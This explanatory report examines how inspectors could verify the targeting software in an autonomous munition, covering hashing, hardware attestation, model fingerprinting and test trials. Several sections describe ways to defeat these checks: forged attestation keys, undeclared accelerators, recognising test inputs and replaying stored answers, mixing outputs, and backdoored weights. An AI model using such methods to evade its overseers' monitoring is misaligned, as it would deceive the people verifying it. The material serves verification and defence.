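The broad criteria were one of several factors that contributed, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

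The inquiry also illustrates that a check before a mission does not guarantee that equipment will work during it. Ground crew tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the flight. The head of RAF Strike Command then recommended a live IFF check after every take-off. Similarly, inspecting a munition in its depot establishes only what was loaded on it at that time.

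### How fast drone software changes in Ukraine

In the scenario of the tyre-covered tanks, an update might have to reach the front within hours. Some software in Ukraine does change that quickly. The German manufacturer Quantum Systems says it can patch the software of its Vector reconnaissance drone the same day, while hardware changes take longer, according to *Quantum Systems and Recce-Strike in Ukraine's Drone Warfare*, published by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The company does not say how many of these patches affect target recognition.

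CSIS gives a clearer figure for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of it to train the model, then remotely upgrades the software at every listening station. Zvook only raises alerts, but collecting examples, retraining and sending out new weights would also work for the tank-hunter.

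CSIS reports that models that recognise targets from a drone are continuously upgraded and frequently retrained on new operational data to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it gives no interval. In June 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* described a shared store of combat data that companies use to train their models, with interceptor drones as a main focus. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* finds that battlefield feedback leads to changes in Russia's Geran attack drone within weeks. The changes are to navigation, communications, payloads and engines, so they are weaker evidence about targeting criteria.

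Most of this software assists a human pilot. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI in Ukraine mainly speeds up analysis and guides drones in the final stretch of an attack, while people still decide whether to kill. CSIS reports that only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine contracted in 2024 had AI-enhanced autonomy. The pace of change for a weapon like the tank-hunter is therefore an extrapolation, but its engineers would face the same decoys and could respond in the same ways.

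A careful review would struggle to keep up with even weekly updates. If the state needed two months to test and approve a build, the munitions in the field would be about eight versions ahead of the latest approved one. The state could hold back updates, but its weapons would then miss disguised tanks. Alternatively, it could decide in advance which changes need a new review.

### Whether the records exist

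An auditor can reconstruct how a weapon's software changed, however fast it changes, if someone has recorded which data produced which weights and which munitions received them. Lugo and Davis examined whether US rules for buying military software would make a programme keep such records. They devised a hypothetical targeting system that combines camera, radar and intercepted-signal data and recommends targets to a human operator. They traced it through the planning documents required by the Defense Department's software acquisition process, and did the same for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights.

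They rated the guidance on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting system, only testing had explicit guidance, and the AI-specific advice on it was in supplementary documents that a programme office might overlook. Guidance on the other four subjects, including traceability and management after fielding, was partial. The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner.

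The rules were strong on cybersecurity but did not clearly require a traceability record for each release, linking the dataset versions, training settings, weights, other software and configuration in the field. Lugo and Davis warn that without such a record, a team investigating a targeting failure may be unable to tell whether the cause was a code flaw, poisoned training data, a tampered model or a bad component from a supplier. The team might also be unable to restore a version known to work.

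In the tank-hunter's case, an auditor who found unfamiliar weights in a munition could tell that they were not the reviewed ones, but would need the release record to determine whether they came from the snow retraining, a compression step or an intruder.

A White House memorandum on buying AI supports continued testing after purchase, performance standards for new versions and a way to return to older ones. But Lugo and Davis found that the guidance for fielded systems had no clear triggers for retraining or reauthorising a model, and no standard method of detecting that its performance had declined. They fear "procedural flattening", in which staff process a major change to a model as an ordinary software update.

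These ratings are one analyst's judgement of written policy, not a measure of what real programmes do. A capable office could keep excellent records without being required to, and classified programmes may have stricter rules. The study did not cover the additional rules for autonomous weapons because its hypothetical system leaves the final decision to a human. Lugo and Davis recommend making the chain of records from data to weights mandatory for AI systems and requiring programmes to define in advance what will trigger retraining, a return to an older version or a new authorisation.

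## Can an inspector prove which software is in the weapon?

The most direct way to check that a munition contains the reviewed software is to copy every file out of it and compare the files, bit by bit, with the reviewed build. A state's own auditors can do that, but a foreign inspector would need a copy of the reviewed build, and few host states would hand over the complete detector of a weapon in service. Hashes let the inspector compare the files without holding them.

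### A hash as a record of inspected code

Mittelsteadt lists five properties that make a hash function, the calculation that produces a hash, useful to inspectors. The same file always produces the same hash, and the calculation is quick. Nobody can easily work back from the hash to the file, and in practice no two files share a hash. Finally, a small change to the file produces a very different hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. If an engineer changed one of the tank-hunter's millions of weights, about half the bits of the hash would change.

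Under Mittelsteadt's 2021 proposal, inspectors who have examined a weapon's software hash all of it, or only the parts the host opened to them, and keep the result. On a later visit they hash the software again, and a different hash means somebody has altered it. Regulators of gaming and voting machines already make such comparisons. Mittelsteadt also imagines a "hashing device", fitted to the weapon, that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result to an observer. He concedes that this would be somewhat invasive.

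Cryptographers have found flaws in some hash functions that the US standards agency NIST once supported. If they found one in the function an inspector relies on, a cheat could write different software with the same hash. Mittelsteadt considers this extremely unlikely for the best functions. He points out that hackers had failed to break Bitcoin's hash function, even though they could have made a fortune by doing so.

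A more practical difficulty is deciding what calculates the hash. If the munition's own software does it, altered software can send the old hash. If the inspectors plug in their own reader, they still depend on the munition's electronics to supply the files that it really runs.

Hashing also protects secrets less well when a file is small. Suppose a settings file contains only a threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, in steps of one hundredth. It has 101 possible versions, so an inspector could hash them all and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

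### A report signed by the hardware

In attestation, a protected part of the device records hashes and signs a report of what the device has loaded. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as an informational document, not a standard.

The device is the "attester" and its report is "evidence". A "verifier" compares the evidence with the measurements expected from approved software, which a "reference value provider" supplies. The verifier passes the result to a "relying party", who decides what to do. An "endorser", typically the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that measures and signs.

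When a foreign inspector visits a depot, the munition is the attester and the inspector is the relying party. The inspector can also act as verifier, and should, because a result from the host's own verifier would only be the host's word. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The crew switches the munition on, and the processor runs a small program from read-only memory. This program and the security chip form the root of trust, the part that the verifier has to trust because nothing else measures it.
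2. The program hashes the next piece of software, records the hash in the security chip, and only then starts that software. Each layer does the same for the one above it, up to the targeting program, the model weights and the mission data.
3. The inspector sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
4. The chip signs its recorded values together with the nonce, using a secret key that should never leave the chip.
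5. The inspector checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the recorded values with the reference values.

The chip stores the record in registers that software cannot overwrite. Software can only add to a register, by this rule:

*r*(new) = *H*( *r*(old) ‖ *m* )

Here *H* is the hash function, *m* is the hash of the file about to load, and ‖ means that the two codes are joined end to end. The register returns to a fixed starting value only when the device restarts. If somebody has altered the targeting program, the altered version's hash is in the register before it runs. Concealing the change would require a value of *m* that brings the register back to the expected result, and a sound hash function makes finding one infeasible.

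*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes a simpler method that small controllers can use. When the request arrives, the root of trust reads the whole program memory and calculates a signed value from the memory and the challenge.

The nonce prevents the host from replaying an old report, but it doesn't establish when the device took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may sign values long after generating them. If the crew switched on the munition on Monday and the inspector sent a challenge on Friday, the signature would date from Friday but the start-up measurements would date from Monday.

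### Separate entries for the program, the weights and the mission data

If every file went into one register, each sortie's new map would change the register's final value. An inspector who saw only that value could not tell a permitted map update from a retrained detector. The tank-hunter therefore needs at least three separate entries. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a non-military system that treats weights this way. It hashes them once at start-up, and a verifier compares the result with the expected hash.

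| Event | Program entry | Weights entry | Mission data entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew loads an approved new map | Matches | Matches | Changed, but approved |
| Engineers install the snow-trained detector | Matches | Differs | Matches |
| The crew lowers the threshold to 0.70 | Matches | Matches | Changed and not approved |
| A programmer corrects a spelling mistake in a menu | Differs | Matches | Matches |

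The mission data entry needs a different kind of reference value, because many files are acceptable. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to check that a value belongs to an approved set or lies within a range. A hash can't be used to check a range, because the hashes of 0.91 and 0.70 look equally random. The munition would have to report the actual threshold so that the verifier could confirm it is at least 0.90. For the permitted area, headquarters could approve each map file and add its hash to a list. Alternatively, a program in the munition could check whether the new area lies inside the approved one, and the program entry would show whether that program was the reviewed one.

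Someone also has to keep the reference values up to date. With weekly updates approved separately in two theatres, the list of values would grow quickly. Staff could compile it only from the kind of release record that Lugo and Davis found US rules do not clearly require. A common file format for such lists is in draft, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

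*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every device have an approved list covering its model, image preparation, supporting software, accelerator settings and allowed versions, with protection against returning to withdrawn versions. Without these safeguards, a depot could reinstall a detector that the state withdrew because it caused the weapon to attack excavators, and an inspector using an out-of-date reference list would still find a match.

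The same researchers, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, propose studying a defence that would make legal review harder. An enemy who captures one device can work out how to fool every other device running the same model, so the researchers suggest giving each device in a fleet a slightly different model. Forty tank-hunters would then have forty sets of weights, each needing its own reference value and tests.

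All three entries would match for the munition that attacked excavators, and for one whose detector somebody sabotaged before the review. Attestation shows only which build is present, so the tests in the legal review have to establish whether that build is acceptable.

### From source code to the installed program

Auditors read source code, the text that programmers write, but the munition contains machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from that text. Compiling the same source twice often gives two different files, because compilers may insert the date or folder names, or arrange parts in a different order. An auditor who compiles the reviewed source may therefore get a different hash from that of the munition's software, even if nobody has cheated.

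A reproducible build removes these differences. The engineers fix the versions of the compiler and its libraries, record every setting, and replace the date with a constant. Anyone who compiles the same source under those conditions gets the same file, bit for bit. The auditor can then hash that file and compare the hash with the program entry in the munition's signed report. A match links the code that people read to the program that the munition loaded. Even then, the auditor could have overlooked a hidden function in the source, or a compromised compiler could have added one.

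Weights are harder to reproduce because training usually starts from random numbers, and large computers may add figures in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Two training runs on the same pictures seldom produce identical weights unless the engineers control both the starting numbers and the order of addition. In practice, auditors would treat the weights as a finished file and compare its hash with that of the file the testers used.

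Compression is easier to check because the rounding is a fixed calculation. An auditor can repeat it on the full-size reviewed weights and check whether the result's hash matches the one found in the munition. A match shows that the compressed detector came from the reviewed weights, but its scores still need testing.

Reproducible builds are mainly useful to the owning state. Türkiye's statement at the UN suggests that a foreign inspector's request for source code would be refused.

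### Checking the weapon while it runs

A start-up measurement records the software only at the moment it is taken. According to *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), an attacker may replace model weights after the device has measured them, or interfere with the calculation so that the output no longer comes from the measured model. Oesch and colleagues also note that finding the correct model in storage does not prove that a later decision used it.

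One remedy is "proof of execution", in which the hardware signs a statement that a particular program ran to completion and produced a particular result. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) implements this for a neural network that classifies camera images on a cheap microcontroller. The proof covers the image capture, the program, the model's identity and the result. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a classification that otherwise took about 1,161 milliseconds, and producing the signed proof took another 230 milliseconds.

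Such a proof could accompany each of the tank-hunter's decisions to attack, and the crew could store it with the engagement record. But the test model was only 76 kilobytes, while a detector with millions of weights would need megabytes and a much faster processor. The design also assumes that the model's supplier is honest. In a foreign inspection, the supplier would be the host state or its contractor, and the inspector would be there to check their honesty.

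Earlier versions of this technique did not allow the program to be interrupted while it ran, which is a problem in an aircraft whose processor also controls its flight. Joia Neto and colleagues developed a version that allows interruptions and records any interference. It slowed eight test programs, run one at a time on a microcontroller, by between 10.6% and 19.8%. When other tasks shared the processor, the largest slowdown rose to 26.8%.

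Another approach is to keep re-checking parts of the model while it runs. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a protected timer triggers checks of a few randomly chosen layers of a language model, and the device resets if a check fails. Suppose the tank-hunter's network has 50 layers, one of which has been altered, and the hardware checks 5 random layers every second. Each check has a 90% chance of missing the altered layer, so the chance that every check misses it is about 12% after 20 seconds (0.9^20) and below 1% after 44. The alteration would therefore probably be detected during a long flight, but the munition could attack something first.

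Engineers can also record the route a program takes through its own code. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) applies this method to programs on ARM processors, which are common in small devices. *RunPBA* (2025) reports that such monitoring slows programs and uses memory, and that many designs need custom hardware that is expensive to adopt. It uses features of off-the-shelf processors instead. Route records are good at revealing hijacked software but much less useful for detecting replaced weights, because a network with new weights can run through the same instructions with different numbers.

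### Delays, lost connections and fleets

Measurements suggest that the age of evidence about a system's software can matter more than the time needed to query it. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) had a simulated emergency vehicle ask a real roadside computer for a green light. The computer had a security chip and checked evidence about its own software before answering. The exchange took a median of 420 milliseconds, of which querying the evidence took 20. But the system refreshed its evidence only every two seconds, and a vehicle at 110 km/h covers 61 metres in that time.

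The study required the evidence to be no older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. Of 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, 46 met this rule with a two-second interval and only 24 with a ten-second one. Munition designers would similarly have to choose how old a report may be when the weapon arms itself.

Nikou and colleagues also point out that, in their set-up, the same computer produced the evidence and acted on the result, so an intruder who controlled it could ignore a bad report. They suggest moving the decision to a separate device. In the tank-hunter, an independent arming circuit could stay open until it received a recent report that matched the reference values.

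Work on drones themselves is less advanced. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes an experimental small drone with attestation, produced by a research programme called HACMS. It also says that managing the keys for large numbers of drones is likely to be difficult, and that intermittent radio links make attestation unreliable. A munition flying through jamming could not answer a challenge, so the last dependable check would probably be at the launcher.

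*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) reports that its "attestor" added about a quarter of a millisecond of delay and 14 megabytes of memory use in tests with two widely used autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4, on an emulated computer. The attestor checks whether incoming commands are valid, not which software the drone has loaded, so these figures are of little use for estimating the delay and memory use of a software identity check.

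An inspector who checks forty munitions one after another leaves another gap, because the host could change the software in the first while the inspector is checking the last. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) examines this problem in networks of small devices, where the checks rarely happen at the same moment. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a proposal for drone swarms in which the drones share their results and reach a consensus. In a depot, challenging all forty munitions at once and then sealing them would be simpler.

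### Parts that nobody measures

The tank-hunter probably has more than one processor. A small computer may fly it while a separate chip built for neural networks, called an accelerator, runs the detector. Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring the main processor reveals nothing about an attached accelerator. The flight computer could load the reviewed weights, record the right hash and sign a valid report while the accelerator ran a different detector stored in its own memory.

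Birkholz and colleagues call equipment made of several modules, such as a large network router, a "composite device". Each module produces evidence about itself, and a lead module collects this evidence and adds a description of the layout. This works if the designers declared every part. An extra processor that the host left out of the declaration would produce no evidence, and the layout description would not mention it.

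An inspector therefore has to open the casing and compare the circuit boards with the declared design. Mittelsteadt proposes looking for AI chips this way, but acknowledges that an ordinary processor may be enough to run AI in a small drone. The inspector would have to account for every component that can run software, whatever its label, including the camera.

### Whose chip signs the report?

A signature shows only that someone used a particular key. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the verifier ultimately trusts the manufacturer to build hardware that measures the software correctly and to protect the keys in the factory. If a key leaks during production, whoever has it can forge evidence.

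The owning state can manage this because it can choose a supplier and keep its own register of keys. It mainly needs to guard against a careless depot or an intruder, rather than its own cheating. Attestation would let it check thousands of munitions quickly, and it could start now.

A buyer has less protection. If the seller supplies the chip, the keys and the reference values, a matching report shows only that the munition runs what the seller says it should. The check would expose tampering in the buyer's depots, but not a seller who shipped a build that differed from the documents. The buyer would be better protected if it recorded the reference values from the munitions that its own testers used.

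The problem is much worse when the weapon belongs to a rival state. If that state, the host, made the security chip, it could have kept a copy of the chip's key and used it to sign any report it liked on an ordinary computer. The inspector could not tell that report from a genuine one, so it would be about as good evidence as a written declaration. If the inspector's country supplied the chip, the host would have reason to fear a hidden transmitter or off switch in its weapon. A commercial chip from a third country might be acceptable to both sides if neither suspected the other of having influence over the maker.

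Birkholz and colleagues also describe a narrower form of trust, in which the verifier accepts the keys of individual devices it has analysed, rather than those of every device from one manufacturer. Two states could examine a batch of chips together and record their keys before the host installed them. They would have to agree on this before production, so it would not help with munitions already in service.

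Even a chip that both sides trust records only the measurements it receives. The common type, the Trusted Platform Module, depends on the start-up program to supply the hashes because it does not read the munition's memory itself. The inspector therefore has to trust that program and the wiring too. The inspector must also be sure that the answer comes from the munition on the bench and not from an unaltered one in the next room. Physical attacks on trusted hardware have succeeded, and a host state can work on its munitions for years in its own workshops.

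Mittelsteadt suggests checking the software with a sensor attached to the weapon, rather than relying on the weapon's own chip. Electronics give off faint radio emissions as they run, and the sensor could compare these with a pattern recorded during the inspection. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a similar method detected injected malware more than 99% of the time. However, ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers can alter the emissions, and he says researchers still need to study the method on learned models. A retrained detector would be hard to identify this way because it might run exactly the same instructions as the old one.

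## Can test inputs show that the model is the one reviewed?

An inspector who can't trust the munition's security chip can still show the munition's detector some pictures and compare its outputs with the reviewed build's. Engineers call a set of test inputs with recorded outputs a model fingerprint. The inspector never handles the weights, so a host state may accept this check more readily than a request to copy files. The pictures also pass through whatever processor runs the detector, including an accelerator that attestation would miss. But the inspector sees only a sample of the detector's behavior.

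### How many ordinary pictures are enough?

Suppose the fielded detector gives a different result from the reviewed one on a fraction *e* of all pictures of some kind. One picture drawn at random misses the difference with probability 1 − *e*. If the inspector draws *n* pictures independently, the probability that they all miss it is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of at least one disagreement, this has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

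*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*), or roughly 3/*e* when *e* is small.

| Share of pictures on which the detectors differ | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If 299 results all agree, the inspector can be 95% confident that the two detectors differ on no more than 1% of such pictures. The result doesn't show which pictures those might be, and they could all be of one model of excavator.

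The fraction *e* depends on the pictures as well as the detectors. In the earlier invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the number of tanks found from 16 to 18 out of 20. The result changed for 10% of tanks, so an inspector would probably discover the change with 29 pictures of tanks. The lower threshold harms civilians by raising the share of civilian vehicles treated as targets from 0.01% to 0.1%, but an inspector using only pictures of civilian vehicles would need about 3,300 to have the same chance of discovering the change.

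The pictures also have to be independent. A thousand video frames of one parked lorry provide little more evidence than a single picture. If somebody has added a backdoor that responds only to a certain painted mark, *e* is practically zero for ordinary pictures, so random testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor.

### Pictures chosen to be sensitive

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) proposed testing a network with pictures for which its output shifts when its weights change slightly. The method was meant to let a cloud company's customers check that the company was running the network they had uploaded.

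Write *f*(*W*, *x*) for the network's output on picture *x* with weights *W*. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount Δ*w*, the output changes by approximately

*f*(*W* + Δ*w*, *x*) − *f*(*W*, *x*) ≈ (∂*f*/∂*W*) · Δ*w*

The customer doesn't know Δ*w*, but can choose *x* to make ∂*f*/∂*W*, the output's sensitivity to the weights, as large as possible. A program does this by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary picture step by step, while keeping the picture close to the original. Any one picture leaves some of the network's units inactive, so small changes to the weights attached to those units don't affect the output. The program therefore picks a few pictures that together activate as many units as possible.

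He and colleagues tested four kinds of alteration, counting one as detected if at least one picture received a different label.

| Alteration | Missed with 1 chosen picture | Missed with 3 chosen pictures | Ordinary pictures needed to miss only 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger added to a face recogniser | 5.93% | under 0.01% | 28 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26% | 0.01% | 125 |
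| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 2.20% | under 0.01% | 116 |
| Network compressed to a quarter of its size | 48.93% | 4.72% | 189 |

The alterations behind these impressive rates were fairly coarse. If 28 ordinary pictures are enough to cut the miss rate to 0.1%, the sampling formula implies that the altered face recogniser labelled about 22% of ordinary pictures differently. The same calculation gives about 4% for the compressed network.

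Detection also depends on how much of the output the inspector can see. For the hidden trigger, testing with one chosen picture missed 5.93% of alterations when the inspector saw only the network's top label, but 0.43% when the inspector also saw that label's probability to two decimal places. A tank-hunter that outputs only "attack" or "don't attack" would give the inspector very little information. But the host has a reason to hide the probabilities, because they would help an enemy design camouflage.

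Later methods use pictures near a decision boundary, where a small change in the weights tips the network from one label to another. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, place them where that boundary is steep, and need only the network's output label. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared five methods on a broader set of alterations, using 270 image classifiers that they had retrained, compressed or otherwise tampered with. Ordinary pictures changed label 7.1% of the time, compared with 13% for pictures from the 2019 method and 49% for those from SDBF.

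Hoque and colleagues also found that whoever runs the network can often recognise the chosen pictures and answer them with a saved copy of the original. Ordinary pictures are harder to recognise, and the test doesn't need very many of them. If the changed network answers 7% of ordinary pictures differently, an inspector would need 221 to be 95% confident of seeing at least ten disagreements, a threshold that avoids relying on a single glitch.

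Creating the 2019 kind of picture requires the model's weights, which a foreign inspector doesn't have. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for language models that doesn't need them. It uses prompts on which two answers are almost tied, because even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. To find these prompts, the researchers send random ones three times each, with the model's deliberate randomness turned down as far as possible, and keep those that produce more than one answer. The method was as accurate as techniques that need more access, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only answers. They ran it on 131 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer a model).

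The equivalent for the tank-hunter would be a picture that scores almost exactly 0.90. An inspector could find one by gradually blurring a picture of a tank until the result changes.

### Outputs that vary by chance

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs of the same model give different answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers. They put the same prompts to a trusted copy and to a commercial service, and measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. Their statistic is

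*D* = (average similarity within the trusted answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* can get by chance, they repeatedly drew both groups from the trusted copy. They then flagged a service only if its *D* was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

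With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. When run in summer 2024 on 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, it detected differences from Meta's published weights in 11. No audit cost more than a dollar. Some of the differences were larger than those produced by substituting a different model.

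A flagged service isn't necessarily worse. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the statistical distance and the difference in accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow" services, which claim to offer well-known models, and warns that passing does not certify faithful service because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

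In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare a remote model with a trusted local copy, using few queries and avoiding patterns that a dishonest provider could spot. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. Such substitution produces individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, whereas legitimate changes in settings tend to shift all the answers a little.

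The tank-hunter's detector is easier to compare in one respect, because the same image file should produce almost the same score every time. The inspector can compare results picture by picture. But if the inspector holds printed pictures in front of the camera, the light and angle vary, and comparing whole groups of scores becomes useful again.

### The same weights on different chips

Even the same image file may produce slightly different scores on two chips because, as in training, the order of addition affects the rounding. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it adds from left to right, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that different generations of graphics chips also round slightly differently, and that standard software libraries may vary the order of addition. Exact repetition therefore requires a single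 chip architecture. He and colleagues reported no false alarms in 2019, but they relied on the network always giving the same output for the same picture.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a check that tolerates rounding noise. The verifier runs a trusted copy of a language model with the provider's random seed, so the copy and the provider's model should produce the same words nearly every time. The verifier then measures how far each of the provider's words departs from what the copy would produce. To set the acceptable difference, they ran the unaltered model on several combinations of chips and software and flagged only differences outside the range seen in those runs.

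The check distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (short pieces of text). A separate version needed only two tokens because it compares condensed records of the network's internal values instead of its word choices. But for one of the three models tested, accepting several types of chip widened the range of accepted results so much that it hid the smallest changes. The check detected them again when both sides used the same hardware.

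Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide what counted as noise. One legitimate software package differed from the others about as much as a mildly compressed model did, so they excluded it from the accepted range. Two states would have to agree on such choices before an inspection, since afterwards each would know which choice favoured it.

Cryptographic proofs that a computation used particular weights are still too slow for routine use on large models. One system needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a language model with seven billion weights.

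Suppose the tank-hunter's reviewed weights give scores that vary by up to 0.002 across the accepted chips. A picture that scores 0.9005 on one chip might score 0.8995 on another and fall below the threshold, even though the weights are the same. Pictures this close to the threshold are the best at revealing a small alteration, but they are also the most likely to cause false alarms. An inspector who can see the scores can ignore differences of 0.002 or less. One who sees only the decision has to use pictures a little further from the threshold, which makes the test less sensitive.

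### From cloud services to a munition

None of these studies tested a weapon. The image experiments used classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, while the tank-hunter's detector finds and scores each object. The methods should carry over in principle, but the detection rates may not.

An approved change can look like tampering. He, Zhang and Lee (2018) acknowledge in *VerIDeep*, a longer version of their paper, that their method can't tell a malicious change from a harmless update, so the customer has to make a new fingerprint after every update. If the state has approved twenty builds, including compressed ones, the inspector needs twenty sets of recorded results. Accepting a munition that matches any of these sets would make it easier for an unapproved build to pass. It would be better to make the host declare which build is in each munition before the inspector chooses the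 pictures.

A secret fingerprint also can't be relied on again once the host has seen it, because the host can store the right answers or train new weights until they reproduce them. He et al. tried a weaker form of this attack, in which the adversary trains the altered network on sensitive pictures of its own. This made the alterations easier to detect. For one of the stop-sign alterations, the miss rate with a single picture fell from 12.26% to 4.82%. But they assumed that the adversary had never seen the customer's pictures.

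Two states could avoid storing secret answers by sealing one munition with the reviewed build at the review and keeping it under joint custody. At each inspection, the inspector would show new pictures to the sealed munition and the fielded one. At ten pictures a second, 30,000 pictures would take 50 minutes per munition, or about 33 hours for forty tested one after another. The host would have to agree to this before fielding the weapon, and the inspector would need good evidence that the sealed munition contained the reviewed build.

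The pictures must also reach the detector that the munition would use in flight. A test connector could instead lead to a hidden computer running the reviewed weights, while the munition flies with different ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes similar tricks by cloud providers, which may recognise test queries or randomly mix the outputs of two models. If mixing sends only one query in ten to the altered detector, the rate of disagreement falls from *e* to *e*/10, and the number of pictures needed to detect a 1% difference rises from 299 to 2,995.

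The inspector can make a stand-in harder to hide by showing the test pictures to the munition's own camera and measuring the signal at its arming circuit. *Michscan* (2025) checks a neural network on a small device by measuring the power the device draws, so the evidence comes from the physical unit. In a depot, the inspector would have to attach the power meter inside the casing, because a hidden computer could otherwise share the supply.

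## Can testing show that the weapon attacks only what it was approved to attack?

A munition can pass every identity check and still attack excavators, so somebody also has to test what the reviewed build does. "It attacks only tanks" is too vague to test. Testers first have to break the certified specification into claims that a measurement could contradict. For the tank-hunter, with invented limits, the list might look like this:

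| Claim | Exact or statistical? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It never attacks an object outside the permitted area | Exact | Analysis of the program, tests of position accuracy |
| It never attacks after the time limit | Exact | Analysis of the program |
| It never attacks an object that scores below 0.90 | Exact | Analysis of the program |
| It treats at most 0.01% of civilian vehicles as targets in the listed conditions | Statistical | Trials on many different vehicles |
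| It finds at least 80% of tanks in the listed conditions | Statistical | Trials on many different tanks |

The permitted area is a set of coordinates and the time limit is a number, so a program can compute whether an attack would break either limit. A program can't check the rule "never attacks a civilian vehicle" in the same way, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are civilian vehicles. Engineers use a neural network for this reason. The specification must therefore allow some error rate and define what testers should count.

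Suppose the permitted error rate is 0.01% per picture. The munition takes ten pictures a second and keeps a lorry in view for a minute, so the lorry has 600 chances to score 0.90. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999^600, or about 6%. Successive pictures are usually alike, so the true figure is between 0.01% and 6%. Setting the limit per vehicle avoids this ambiguity, provided that each vehicle stays in view about as long in the test as in use.

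Researchers usually report a detector's mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are right. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that because mAP covers many thresholds, it doesn't directly give the miss rate or the number of false alarms at the threshold in use. A specification of "85% mAP" would omit the number reviewers need most, which is how often a civilian vehicle scores at least 0.90.

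### Trials, recordings and simulations

On a test range, testers can fly the real munition over vehicles placed there, with a recorder instead of a warhead, and log every object it would have attacked. By the sampling formula used for test pictures, 300 independent trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, and only for conditions like those of the trials. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim. Showing that the tank-hunter meets its limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

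Independent trials are hard to arrange. If a test range has only twelve civilian vehicles, 300 passes over them reveal little about how the weapon would respond to a vehicle the range lacks, such as an excavator. Each extra condition also multiplies the number of trials needed. Three seasons, three kinds of light and four kinds of ground make 36 combinations, and 30,000 trials in each would come to more than a million.

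Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests run on computers. In replay, engineers feed recorded camera footage to the detector and compare its results with human labels. They can run a new build on all their recordings overnight, which suits weekly updates. But the footage follows the old flight path even if the new build would have steered the munition towards a different vehicle. Engineers also have to reserve some recordings for testing only, because a network usually does better on pictures it was trained on.

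A simulator redraws the scene as the munition turns, and engineers can use it to test situations that would be hard to stage on a range, such as a school bus between two tanks. The detector may score a simulated bus differently from a real one, so engineers should first reproduce some range trials in the simulator and compare the scores. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the munition's real computer to the simulator, so the test also exposes faults in the chip and in timing.

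In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots warned the UN expert group that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. The tank-hunter's detector is nearly deterministic, but its surroundings vary widely, and a simulator includes only the conditions someone thought to add.

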